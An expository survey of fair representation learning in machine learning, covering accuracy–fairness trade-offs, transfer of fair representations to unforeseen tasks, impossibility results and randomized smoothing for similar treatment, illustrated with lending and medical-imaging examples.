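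## What hiding group membership costs in accuracy

If two groups repay loans at different rates, a bank that approves both at the same rate must make mistakes, however good its data are. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that under this constraint, called demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their repayment rates. The accuracy loss that a bank measures in practice can be much larger than this minimum or close to zero, and it can be misleading if the labels are biased.

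### The minimum error under demographic parity

Suppose the base rates, the shares of applicants who would repay, are b = 0.5 for the Blue group and g = 0.3 for the Green group. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate, q. A group's error rate is the share of its members who would default but whom the bank approves, plus the share who would repay but whom it refuses.

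If 50 of 100 Blue applicants would repay and the bank approves only 40, it refuses at least 10 people who would repay. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its approval rate:

e_Blue ≥ |b − q| and e_Green ≥ |g − q|

By the triangle inequality, going from b to g by way of q is at least as far as going directly, so

|b − g| ≤ |b − q| + |q − g| ≤ e_Blue + e_Green

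The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.2.

| Approval rate in both groups | Lowest possible Blue error | Lowest possible Green error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

At an approval rate of 0.3, the bank refuses 20 of every 100 Blue applicants even though they would repay. At 0.5, it lends to 20 of every 100 Green applicants even though they will default. Whatever rate it chooses, at least one group has an error rate of 0.1 or more.

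The proof covers every decision rule, whether or not it uses a representation. It also does not account for the sizes of the groups. If Green applicants are only 10% of all applicants, a bank that approves half of each group could be wrong about just 2% of applicants overall but 20% of the Green ones.

### Leaving some group information in

Most encoders leave some information about the group in the representation, so approval rates can differ by up to the total variation distance between the groups' representations. The path from b to g then has an extra step, from one group's approval rate to the other's, and the minimum falls:

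e_Blue + e_Green ≥ |b − g| − demographic parity gap ≥ |b − g| − total variation distance

At a distance of 0.05, the error rates add up to at least 0.15. At 0.2, the minimum is zero, because a perfect predictor has a parity gap of exactly 0.2. A certificate that limits every consumer's gap to 0.05 therefore also proves that no consumer can get the combined error rate below 0.15.

Zhao and Gordon trained the same network on the Adult dataset with and without an adversary that predicted sex, and varied the adversary's weight. In this dataset, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners, so under exact parity the error rates for men and women would add up to at least 0.197.

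| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Men's error + women's error | Difference between the two | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. Increasing the weight to 50 barely reduced the gap further but raised the error by another 3.5 percentage points.

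The theorem doesn't explain these increases, because its bound forces a loss of accuracy only on classifiers that are already very accurate. The ordinary network's error rates already added up to 0.275, above the bound of 0.197, so in principle it could have reached parity without more errors. The extra errors must have other causes, such as features that predict both sex and income, or the difficulty of adversarial training.

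Zhao and Gordon also proved that hiding group membership can bring the groups' error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. On the Adult dataset, the difference between men's and women's error rates fell only slightly, from 0.115 to 0.106 at best.

#### Equalized odds

A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups. But when prediction is imperfect, requiring equalized odds can reduce accuracy. In the original lending example, 60% of Blue applicants and 20% of Green ones had a steady income, and 80% of steady earners and 30% of irregular earners repaid. Approving only the steady earners is the right decision for 148 of the 200 applicants, or 74%. But it approves 80% of the Blue applicants who would repay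 and only 40% of the Green ones. If the bank knows only income, it can equalize these rates only by giving steady and irregular earners the same chance of a loan, and then it is right half the time.

### The cost to honest data consumers

Demographic parity lowers accuracy even when the bank has all the data, and hiding the group from the bank can lower it further. In the same example, a trusted bank that knows each applicant's income and group can reach parity with the quota, which approves every steady earner and a random half of the irregular Green earners. Suppose instead that a producer doesn't trust the bank and releases a representation computed from income alone. Because income is a proxy feature, a representation that hides the group completely must be the same for everyone.

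| What the bank receives | Demographic parity? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income | no | 74% |
| Income and group | yes | 66% |
| A representation of income that hides the group | yes | 50% |

The 16-point gap between the last two rows is an example of the cost of mistrust. *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019) measures this as the loss in the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The loss can't be negative, because a trusted party with the original data could always compute the representation and use that.

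Hiding group membership doesn't reduce accuracy when all the people who share a code would have received the same decision from the trusted party. A producer who knew the bank's task and saw each applicant's group could release the quota's decisions as a code. The code would be "approve" for 60% of each group, so it would reveal nothing about the group, and the bank would be as accurate as with the quota. A producer who doesn't know the task has no way to choose such a code.

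McNamara (2019), in *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, gives an upper limit for producers in that position:

cost of mistrust ≤ (l_Y + λ · l_S) × average reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the distance that cleaning moves a person's record. l_Y limits how quickly the chance of repaying can change between nearby records, l_S sets the same limit for the chance of belonging to one group, and λ is the weight on fairness. If l_Y is 0.5, l_S is 1 and λ is 0.5, an average reconstruction error of 0.1 causes a loss of at most (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.1. The producer can measure the reconstruction error without repayment labels, but has to assume a value for l_Y.

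Cleaning can also damage individual fairness by moving similar people's records apart. McNamara proved a limit on this damage too. Suppose cleaning moves 5% of records by more than 0.1. If a consumer applies a rule that was individually fair on the original records to the cleaned ones, at most 10% of randomly chosen pairs will receive outcomes that differ by more than the pair's distance plus 0.2.

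In return, the producer gets a limit on every consumer's parity gap and on the ratio between the groups' approval rates, which the US 80% rule uses. The ratio is more sensitive than the gap. In the three-cell example from the previous section, cell 3 held 20% of Blue applicants and 40% of Green ones. A bank that approved only applicants in this cell would have a gap of 0.2 but would approve Blue applicants at half the Green rate. The worst possible ratio depends on the cell that reveals the most about group membership, even if hardly anybody is in it, and McNamara's estimates of this ratio were noisier than those of the gap.

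McNamara and colleagues conclude that the benefits come from restricting consumers who want to discriminate, and the costs from restricting everyone else in the same way. A fair representation is therefore most useful when the producer can't trust the consumers or can't foresee who they will be. If a single bank reports its decisions to a regulator and faces real penalties, other methods may be better. A reviewer of Zhao and Gordon's NeurIPS 2019 paper pointed out that Menon and Williamson had already worked out the best trade-off for a trusted party. When such a party knows each person's group, it can set a separate cut-off for each group. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) cites experiments by Cruz and Hardt in which methods that altered the data or the training rarely beat separate cut-offs applied to an accurate model's scores.

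In 2017 experiments on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, McNamara and colleagues found that prediction became only slightly worse as they removed more information about group membership, particularly on Adult. They suggest that this happens when other features predict the label and have little to do with the group.

### Why removal cannot help on similar test data

Zhao and Gordon's bound needs different base rates. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, made a more general argument. They concluded that if the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, a representation cannot both remove group information that an ordinary model would use and keep everything that helps to predict the label. For a model that diagnoses skin lesions, with race as the sensitive attribute, the argument runs as follows:

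1. An image has two parts. The disease causes one of them, the appearance of the lesion. The sensitive attribute causes the other, the pigmentation of the skin.
2. A representation that reveals nothing about the group can depend only on the lesion.
3. A well-trained ordinary model uses whatever helps to predict the label and ignores the rest.
4. Removing group information therefore changes something only if pigmentation helps to predict the label in the training data, even when the lesion is known.
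5. Removal loses nothing only if pigmentation does not help to predict the label in the test data when the lesion is known.
6. If the two datasets have the same distribution, pigmentation either helps in both or in neither, so conditions 4 and 5 cannot both hold.

Researchers usually create test data by splitting one dataset at random, so the training and test data have the same distribution. Jones and colleagues use their result to explain why several large comparisons found no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

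#### How far the assumptions hold

Step 3 assumes unlimited data. With few examples, an ordinary model may rely on pigmentation by accident, and removing that information could then improve predictions even on test data that resembles the training data. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much for large networks trained on large datasets. Such an improvement is more plausible for small medical datasets.

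The lending example doesn't fit the division in step 1, because income predicts repayment and also differs between the groups. Hiding the group also hid income, which lowered accuracy from 74% to 50%. According to step 4, accuracy should not have changed, because the group adds nothing once the bank knows an applicant's income. The argument can therefore understate the loss when the useful features reveal the group. Jones and colleagues do note that using only the first part of the record does not guarantee a fair representation.

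Step 2 also has exceptions. Suppose half of each group would repay, but the Blue applicants who repay are the steady earners and the Green applicants who repay are the seasonal workers. An encoder that sees both income and group can output only whether each applicant will repay. This output predicts repayment perfectly and reveals nothing about group, even though the encoder used group to compute it. Such an encoding is impossible when base rates differ, because a representation with the same distribution in both groups leads to the same average prediction for both.

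Finally, the argument is about lost information, which doesn't always reduce accuracy. If hiding group membership lowers someone's estimated chance of repaying from 0.8 to 0.7, information has been lost, but a bank with a cut-off of 0.5 still approves the loan. The argument also doesn't establish how large the loss is, so it is consistent with the small losses that McNamara and colleagues measured.

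### Experiments on medical images

Removing group information might still help if the training data contain a bias that the test data do not. Jones and colleagues tested this by adding three kinds of bias to one group's training data and evaluating on data without the added bias. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives examples of how each kind could arise.

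| Bias | Possible cause | Change to one group's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Patients in one area have their scans at a different stage of the disease | Blur half of the images that show disease |
| Prevalence | Unequal access to health care affects how common the disease is | Delete half of the patients with disease |
| Annotation | A language model labels reports in one language less accurately | Label half of the patients with disease as healthy |

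The experiments covered eleven pairings of a sensitive attribute with one of five datasets. For each pairing, Jones and colleagues trained an ordinary network, a network with an adversary, and the class-conditional method CFair on the original data and on the three biased versions. They used five random seeds for each setup, for a total of 660 training runs.

When neither the training data nor the test data had added bias, the adversary left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all eleven combinations, which agrees with the theoretical argument.

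With added bias, the results depended on how easily a network could tell the groups apart, which Jones and Glocker report as the AUC of a network trained to predict the group from the image.

| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | retina | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000 | skin | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | skin | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | chest X-ray | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
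| MIMIC | chest X-ray | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Averaged over the three biases, removing information about group membership improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group when the groups were easy to tell apart, and left the other group's accuracy about the same. When the groups were hard to tell apart, it made accuracy substantially worse for both. Jones and colleagues suggest that the signs of disease and group membership are entangled in this second case, so the adversary removes both.

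The improvement occurred mainly with presentation bias. For prevalence and annotation bias, removing group information helped little even when the groups were easy to tell apart. All six combinations with an AUC above 0.9 come from the two chest X-ray datasets, so the experiments can't fully distinguish the effect of easily identified groups from that of other differences between the X-ray datasets and the rest, such as their size. CFair showed the same overall pattern.

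#### Why telling the groups apart matters

A network that can recognize a patient's group can learn a separate rule for each group, and so can copy a bias that affects only one of them. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and in each, 60% of patients with a certain X-ray pattern have a disease. In one group, the training data wrongly label a quarter of these sick patients as healthy, so only 45% of patients with the pattern have a positive label. A network that recognizes the group learns a probability of 45% for these patients and, with a cut-off of 50%, misses the disease. If the network can't recognize the group, it learns the average, 52.5%, and detects the disease in both groups.

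Jones and Glocker ran this experiment with the same eleven combinations. They mislabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group, trained ten networks on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels. No combination with an AUC below 0.9 showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to tell apart, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

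Hiding the group would help in this X-ray example, but not if the bias were stronger. If half of the sick patients in one group were mislabelled, as in the annotation experiments of Jones and colleagues, 30% of that group's patients with the pattern would have a positive label, and the average across both groups would be 45%. A network that couldn't recognize the group would then miss the disease in both groups. This may be one reason removal did little against annotation bias.

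### When the labels are biased

A bank usually measures accuracy against its own records, so a loss of accuracy may only mean that a model has stopped reproducing the errors in those records. Suppose the recorded base rates are still 0.5 for Blue and 0.3 for Green, but 50% of Green applicants would actually repay, and the records wrongly show 20 of every 100 Green applicants as defaulters. The Blue records are correct, and all three rules below make no mistakes about Blue applicants.

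| Rule | Approvals per 100, Blue / Green | Green error, recorded labels | Green error, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone whom the records show as repaying | 50 / 30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Approve everyone who would truly repay | 50 / 50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Follow the records, then approve 20 more Green applicants by lot | 50 / 50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Measured against the recorded labels, the perfect rule in the second row has exactly the minimum error that Zhao and Gordon derived. Measured against the true labels, parity does not reduce accuracy, and the biased rule is the inaccurate one. But the last row also satisfies parity, and it matches the true labels less closely than the biased records did. Only about 6 of the 20 additional people chosen by lot would repay. Parity improves true accuracy only if the model has some other way to identify the people who would repay.

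*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a model by its accuracy in an imagined fair world, of which the observed data give a distorted picture. One of its examples is a US health care algorithm that used past spending to measure medical need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. To correct the bias, a method has to raise the scores of the patients who are sicker, and equalizing average scores across the two groups doesn't ensure this.

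#### Training on biased data and testing on fair data

Several experiments have tested models on fairer labels than those used in training. Favier and colleagues describe simulations in which Wick and colleagues generated labels independent of group membership, then introduced bias into the labels and the sampling. In some settings, models trained on the biased data predicted the original fair labels more accurately with a fairness method than without one.

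Simulated data may be unrealistically simple, but real datasets with both biased and fairer labels are rare. Defrance and colleagues used one with 856 school students. The training labels were people's guesses about the students' results, and the test labels were the actual results. The ten methods they compared included LAFTR and Zemel and colleagues' prototypes. Favier and colleagues report that controlled experiments with two sets of labels support the view that the usual trade-off is partly an illusion. Defrance and colleagues caution that such datasets are often small and some bias probably remains in the actual results.

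Biased labels seem to increase unfairness more than a shortage of data about one group does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were changed to negative. Unfairness grew with the share of changed labels, mostly because true positive rates fell in that group. Reducing the group's share of the data had a considerably smaller effect.

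#### Biased samples

Biased sampling can distort the fairness measure as well as the accuracy. Suppose each group has 50 steady and 50 irregular earners, and 80% of steady earners and 20% of irregular earners repay, so both groups have a base rate of 50%. The correct model gives steady earners a score of 0.8 and irregular earners a score of 0.2, for an average of 0.5 in each group. If half of the Green applicants who repay are missing from the data, the sample contains 30 steady and 45 irregular Green earners, and the correct model's average score for them falls to 0.44.

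On this sample, the correct model appears to have a parity gap of 0.06, and training it to close this gap would make it less correct. Favier and colleagues proved that, if the features predict the label, this happens whenever selection removes a larger share of positive cases than negative ones from one group and leaves the other group unaffected.

A producer therefore needs to know how the data became biased, but can only partly work this out from the data. In one of Favier and colleagues' small examples, every man with a PhD had a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree had a negative one. If a biased process had flipped men's labels at random in either direction, there would be exceptions, so the men's true rate of positive labels must be the observed 71%. By the same reasoning, the women's true rate is at most 41%. Under these assumptions, label bias alone can't have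 produced this dataset from a population with equal base rates.

In other datasets, differences between groups could have several explanations, a problem Jones and Glocker call "no fair lunch". Any method for reducing bias rests on assumptions about which differences are unfair, and someone who knows the field has to supply them. For example, a disease may be more common in one group's records because of physiology or because of unequal access to care. A diagnostic model should use the difference if the cause is physiology.

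### Levelling down

Making groups more equal does not necessarily make anybody better off. Suppose a screening model detects a disease in 90 of 100 sick Blue patients and 70 of 100 sick Green patients. If the hospital changes the model so that it misses another 20 Blue patients, the equal opportunity gap falls to zero. No Green patient benefits, and 20 Blue patients lose the chance of early treatment. Critics call this levelling down. Jones and colleagues cite several studies in which group fairness methods reached equality by worsening performance for some or all groups.

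Zhao and Gordon's table of results on the Adult dataset implies that adding an adversary with a weight of 50 raised the error rate from 19.5% to 23.6% for men and from 8.0% to 12.4% for women. The two groups then received positive predictions at nearly the same rate, but the difference between their error rates hardly changed.

How much this matters depends on the decision. If a bank has a fixed number of loans, refusing an applicant from one group can make a loan available to someone in the other, but missing one patient's disease doesn't help to find anyone else's. Jones and colleagues note that research in fields such as medical diagnosis has therefore moved from equalizing performance towards making it as high as possible for every group. A hospital that reports only the gap in detection rates can't show which it has done, because the gap is zero whether it raises the Green rate to 90%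 or lowers the Blue rate to 70%.

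## Reusing a fair representation for tasks not known in advance

A representation is mainly worth releasing when data consumers will use it for predictions that the data producer can't foresee. If a bank will only ever predict repayment, the producer could instead release one bit per applicant, "approve" or "refuse". Yet most researchers test a representation on the same task they used to train it. When Pouget and colleagues tested five methods on other tasks in 2024, performance fell, and some of the supposedly fair representations led to larger gaps between groups than the raw data.

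### The single-bit argument

Pouget and colleagues argue that testing on the training task alone makes fair representation learning pointless:

1. To test a representation, researchers train a classifier on it for the training task, then report the classifier's accuracy and demographic parity gap.
2. Suppose the producer replaces each person's representation with that classifier's answer, 0 or 1. A consumer who repeats the answer gets the same accuracy and the same gap, so the test result doesn't change.
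3. The bit is also easier to check. It allows only four classifiers: approve everyone, approve nobody, follow the bit, or reverse it. The first two have no gap and the last two have equal gaps, so the producer needs to measure only one number.
4. By this test, the best representation is therefore the best fair prediction for the training task, and finding it is ordinary fair classification.

The code described in the last section records only the decisions made under the lending quota. That would suit the bank, but a car dealer who wanted to know which applicants will soon buy a car would learn only whether the bank should lend to them. A much richer representation could get the same score on repayment, so the usual test would not distinguish the two. Many well-known methods also give the reconstruction loss a weight of zero, so their training does not reward the encoder for keeping more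 information than the first task needs.

### The TransFair benchmark

Pouget and colleagues built a benchmark called TransFair to measure how much this matters. It has two datasets, each with one training task and four transfer tasks that the encoder never sees during training. The first covers 183,896 working Californians from 2014 census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The second uses the Heritage Health records, with age (above or below 60) as the sensitive attribute.

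The transfer tasks were chosen by how often a person's label matches their label in the training task. Tasks are called unrelated when the labels match 50% of the time, which is only roughly right, because two unrelated labels that each apply to 30% of people would match for 58% of them. Each task also had to be neither trivial nor hopeless for a model trained on the raw data, and that model had to show a fairness gap worth reducing.

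| Task | Same label as training task | Accuracy, raw data | Accuracy, always the commoner label | Gap, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Census:** income above $50,000 (training) | 100% | 80.0% | 64.2% | 0.065 |
| Earnings | 86.3% | 84.2% | 77.9% | 0.066 |
| Income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 80.1% | 54.7% | 0.055 |
| Travel time to work | 59.3% | 72.7% | 59.5% | 0.066 |
| Weeks worked in the year | 54.5% | 82.1% | 73.0% | 0.054 |
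| **Health:** illness index above zero (training) | 100% | 75.1% | 68.0% | 0.358 |
| Metabolic disorders | 70.3% | 78.4% | 65.1% | 0.394 |
| Neurological disorders | 63.3% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 0.242 |
| Joint disorders | 61.9% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 0.174 |
| Miscellaneous conditions | 50.0% | 78.4% | 61.9% | 0.201 |

The five methods were FARE, fair normalizing flows, Gupta and colleagues' method, Moyer and colleagues' mutual-information method, and sIPM-LFR, which trains an encoder against a simple adversary. All five used the training task's labels and no reconstruction loss. For each task, Pouget and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the finished representations five times and recorded the average accuracy and the largest gap.

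All the methods did reasonably well on closely related tasks, such as earnings and metabolic disorders, but much worse on the least related ones, weeks worked and miscellaneous conditions. On weakly related health tasks, some representations led to larger gaps than a model trained on the raw data without any fairness measures. FARE looked best on the training tasks, but sIPM-LFR matched or slightly beat it on others, including travel time.

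When Pouget and colleagues trained FARE on each transfer task's own labels, it balanced accuracy and fairness reasonably well on all of them, so the transfer tasks were not simply harder. The health results are more informative than the census results, because the census gaps were only about 0.06 to begin with and left little to improve.

### How a fair representation can widen a gap

Suppose the car dealer's future customers are exactly the people who now have an old car. Among both Blue and Green applicants, 60% of steady earners and 45% of irregular earners have one. With the full records, the dealer would send offers to exactly these people, 54% of Blue applicants and 48% of Green ones, a gap of 0.06.

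The producer considers only repayment, so it releases only income. With only that column, steady earners are the only people more likely than not to buy a car, so the dealer sends offers to all of them. Offers therefore go to 60% of Blue applicants and 20% of Green applicants, a gap of 0.40. The dealer does not intend to discriminate. The gap arises because the encoder removed the column the dealer needed and kept one that differs between the groups.

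The representation still lowers the worst-case gap. A consumer with the full records, including the postcode, could have caused a gap of 0.60, but nobody can cause one above 0.40 with income alone. An honest consumer's actual gap can therefore rise even when the limit on every classifier's gap is valid and lower than before. The FARE certificate of 0.391 on Heritage Health, described earlier, would allow a gap more than twice the 0.174 that the raw data give for joint disorders.

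TransFair therefore doesn't contradict the certificates, and most of the tested methods have none anyway.

### What a reconstruction loss gains and loses

The obvious remedy is to train the encoder to keep the whole record. Pouget and colleagues tried this with three of the methods by replacing the task loss with a reconstruction loss. For FARE, they chose the tree's questions so that the people in each cell had similar records, rather than the same label.

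FARE improved significantly on the weakly related and unrelated tasks but got worse on the closely related ones. The other two methods improved slightly on some tasks, such as predicting weeks worked, but their representations were still of little use for predicting miscellaneous conditions. Pouget and colleagues suggest that combining the two losses may often work best, though they didn't test this.

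The settings that improve FARE may also leave it without a certificate. The original version used at most 200 cells, while the search for good reconstruction settings went up to 12,800. Above 200 cells, the certificate generally can't be calculated. A producer who wants both a detailed representation and a proved limit would need far more data or a different method.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

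Luo and colleagues included one transfer test in their 2025 comparison, on Heritage Health with gender as the sensitive attribute. They chose each method's settings using the illness index, then tested how well age could be predicted from the representations. Predictions were worst with FARE, LAFTR and CFair, which had all been trained on the illness labels. This agrees with TransFair.

More surprisingly, LAFTR, LMIFR and ICVAE broke the chosen fairness limits more often on the new task. LMIFR and ICVAE had trained without labels, so the illness index could have influenced them only through the choice of settings. Leaving labels out of training is evidently not enough if the producer still picks the final version by its fairness on one task. FRG's failure rate stayed within its guaranteed limit on this task too. Adding labels to FRG's training brought only an insignificant improvement on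 the training task. This suggests that a general representation needn't perform much worse there, but the evidence covers only one method and one transfer task.

Kenfack and colleagues' pretrained model, FairTFM, lets the producer reuse a network that computes a new representation for each task. They tested it on 12 tasks from six other datasets, as well as the census tasks described earlier. On these 12 tasks, an established method that enforces fairness while training a classifier lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.803 to about 0.70. FairTFM with a low fairness weight kept an AUC of 0.803, and its gaps were 20–33% smaller than that method's. With age as the sensitive attribute, however, the established method gave the better balance of accuracy and equalized odds on census data.

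FairTFM is convenient for a company that wants to be fair on many tasks, but whoever runs it has the original records, so it gives no protection against a data consumer who doesn't want to be fair.

The same problem arises when a producer shares a model that consumers can retrain. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) reports experiments in which, however strongly the upstream developer enforced fairness, some way of fine-tuning the downstream model could undo it. The upstream developer's choice still affected the trade-offs available downstream. A fairness guarantee for every downstream classifier makes sense only if consumers receive the encoder's output and cannot alter the encoder.

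### What no representation can guarantee

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no method can provide some fairness guarantees. They asked whether a representation can ensure that every classifier built on it is fair, even one designed by a hostile user. The answer depends on the fairness measure and on what may change between tasks.

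| Measure | One known task, fixed population | Two tasks, fixed population | Any population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | possible | possible | impossible |
| Equalized odds | possible | impossible if both tasks need perfect accuracy and base rates differ in either | impossible |
| Predictive rate parity | only if base rates are equal | only if base rates are equal | impossible |

The "any population" column leaves out representations that are the same for everyone.

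If a rule approves some people and refuses others, there is a possible pool of applicants in which it approves every member of one group, Blue or Green, and refuses every member of the other. The demographic parity gap in that pool is 1. No encoder can prevent this, because the producer doesn't control who applies.

Such a pool is extreme. A smaller change does limited damage because, as the section on certificates showed, the limit rises by at most twice the shift within each group. A different ratio of group sizes does no harm by itself, so Lechner and colleagues' own illustration is less troubling than they suggest. They describe a producer whose data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. The guarantee fails if the applicants from each group are different kinds of people from those in the producer's data, as may well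 happen at another branch or for another type of loan.

With equalized odds, a second task causes problems even if the population never changes. Suppose the bank's representation allows perfect prediction of both who will repay and who will open a savings account. Whoever uses the representation can then use either prediction for either purpose. Suppose also that in both groups, 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters open an account. Using the savings prediction to decide on loans then satisfies equalized odds, because both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%.

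The reverse fails when a consumer predicts savings from repayment. Of 100 Blue applicants, 60 repay, so 48 repayers and 12 defaulters open accounts. Of 100 Green applicants, 40 repay, so 32 repayers and 18 defaulters do. The true positive rate is the share of account holders who repay, which is 48/60 = 80% for Blue and 32/50 = 64% for Green. Lechner and colleagues proved that, for any pair of tasks, the two rates can be equal in both directions only if the groups' base rates are equal, or if the tasks are the same or exact opposites.

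A single-bit representation that records only who will repay satisfies equalized odds for every classifier, but adding a second useful bit can break this guarantee. The theorem requires perfect accuracy and exact fairness, so it doesn't rule out approximate versions. The example also depends on the consumer using a strange rule.

**Predictive rate parity** requires that, among people who receive the same decision, the same share of each group would repay. A consumer of any representation can approve everyone. If the bank did this, 60% of Blue applicants and 40% of Green applicants would repay, so no representation can guarantee parity even for a single task. This failure is due more to the measure than to the representation, since it would occur even if the representation contained no information.

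Releasing a separate representation for each task to avoid these problems can reveal people's groups when a consumer combines the representations. In an example from Lechner and colleagues, two yes-or-no features are each evenly split within both groups, so neither reveals anyone's group by itself. But the features agree for every Blue person and differ for every Green one, so a consumer who has both can identify everybody's group.

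### Narrower guarantees

Earlier positive results still hold because they rest on more information. Lechner and colleagues point out that in most of the literature, the producer of the representation already has data from the population on which fairness will be measured, and the task's labels if the measure needs them. A later version of the work, *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022), asks researchers to state which tasks and populations a guarantee covers.

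*Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (Oneto, Donini and colleagues, 2019) explicitly assumes that the training tasks and future tasks are random draws from one common distribution of tasks. Under this assumption, results on enough training tasks are evidence about results on the next one. A producer with a single training task, or with consumers whose interests are quite different, can't rely on this.

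Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, keep the population fixed and limit the promise to tasks that the representation predicts well. They use two numbers, both from 0 to 1:

- α is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two groups' representations.
- β is an upper limit on 1 minus the same distance between people with positive and negative labels. It can be close to 0 only if the representation predicts the task well.

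They proved that seven measures of unfairness, including the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps, are each at most C · max(α, β) for every classifier that uses the representation. C depends on the measure, the base rates and the group sizes.

A low α is not enough by itself. Suppose half of each group would repay, and the representation is 1 for Blue repayers and Green defaulters and 0 for everyone else. Half of each group gets a 1, so α can be 0. But a bank that approves the 1s accepts every Blue repayer and no Green repayers, so the equal opportunity gap is 1. Half of all repayers and half of all defaulters get a 1, so the representation is useless for predicting repayment and β is 1.

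Shen and colleagues reply that nobody is likely to deploy predictions this poor. That is reasonable for consumers who want accuracy, but not for those who want to discriminate. The producer also can't calculate β until the task is known. Still, the result gives a second reason to keep as much information as possible, since a richer representation predicts more tasks well and the guarantee then covers more of them. Shen and colleagues trained encoders with an MMD penalty and a loss that needs no task labels. Predictions on unseen tasks became fairer, and all the limits the researchers calculated held.

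Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, design the pre-processing for a known task instead of trying to support unknown ones. They argue that requiring the whole dataset to be independent of the sensitive attribute is too strict. If a bank predicts repayment from savings, which don't differ between groups, its decisions are fair even if the data also include postcodes, which do. A data producer who insists on fair data must scramble the postcodes anyway. In general, a prediction can't be more strongly associated with the group than the data it is based on, and the association may be much weaker.

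Sohn and colleagues therefore penalize only the association between the sensitive attribute and the predictions for one chosen task. They release a full modified dataset rather than a single bit, so consumers can train their own models. They derive conditions under which those models also become fairer and stay accurate. In a small simulation, three kinds of model balanced accuracy and fairness better on this data than on data from two task-independent methods. The guarantee covers only models that predict the chosen task, so the car dealer would again have no guarantee.

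## Randomized smoothing as a guarantee of similar treatment

When a bank smooths its lending model, the guarantee of similar treatment holds for any starting model and needs no repayment labels. But the added noise can lower accuracy, and the bank has to run its model many times for each applicant.

### The certified radius

Suppose the bank's model reads an applicant's income and savings, in units of $10,000, and answers "approve" or "refuse". The bank smooths it as follows:

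1. Add a random number to each entry in the record, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on the altered record and note the answer.
3. Repeat both steps many times with new random numbers.
4. Work out the share of copies that received each answer, and use the most common answer as the decision.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far a record can move before this decision can change. If p_A is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy and p_B that of the runner-up, the decision stays the same within a distance of

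R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An applicant with the same savings and $6,000 less income, at a distance of 0.6, would therefore get the same answer. So would an applicant with $4,000 less income and $4,000 less in savings, at a distance of 0.57.

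The proof is based on the worst possible model. Among all models that approve 90% of the noisy copies, the one that loses the most approvals when the record moves has a straight boundary perpendicular to the move. After a move of length δ, it approves a share Φ(1.28 − δ/σ) of the copies, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This share is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and 50% at 0.64. Two earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same procedure. Cohen and colleagues showed that theirs is the largest radius that can be derived from the two probabilities alone.

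The bank cannot calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so it estimates p_A from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the likely winner and 100,000 new copies to compute a lower confidence limit on its probability. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure gives no answer. They set the limit so that the chance of certifying a false radius was at most 0.1%.

If 900 of 1,000 copies are approved, the lower limit is about 0.87 and the radius is 0.56 instead of 0.64. If 90,000 of 100,000 are approved, the radius is 0.63. The sample size also caps the radius. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the radius with noise of 0.5 is at most 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.91 for 100,000.

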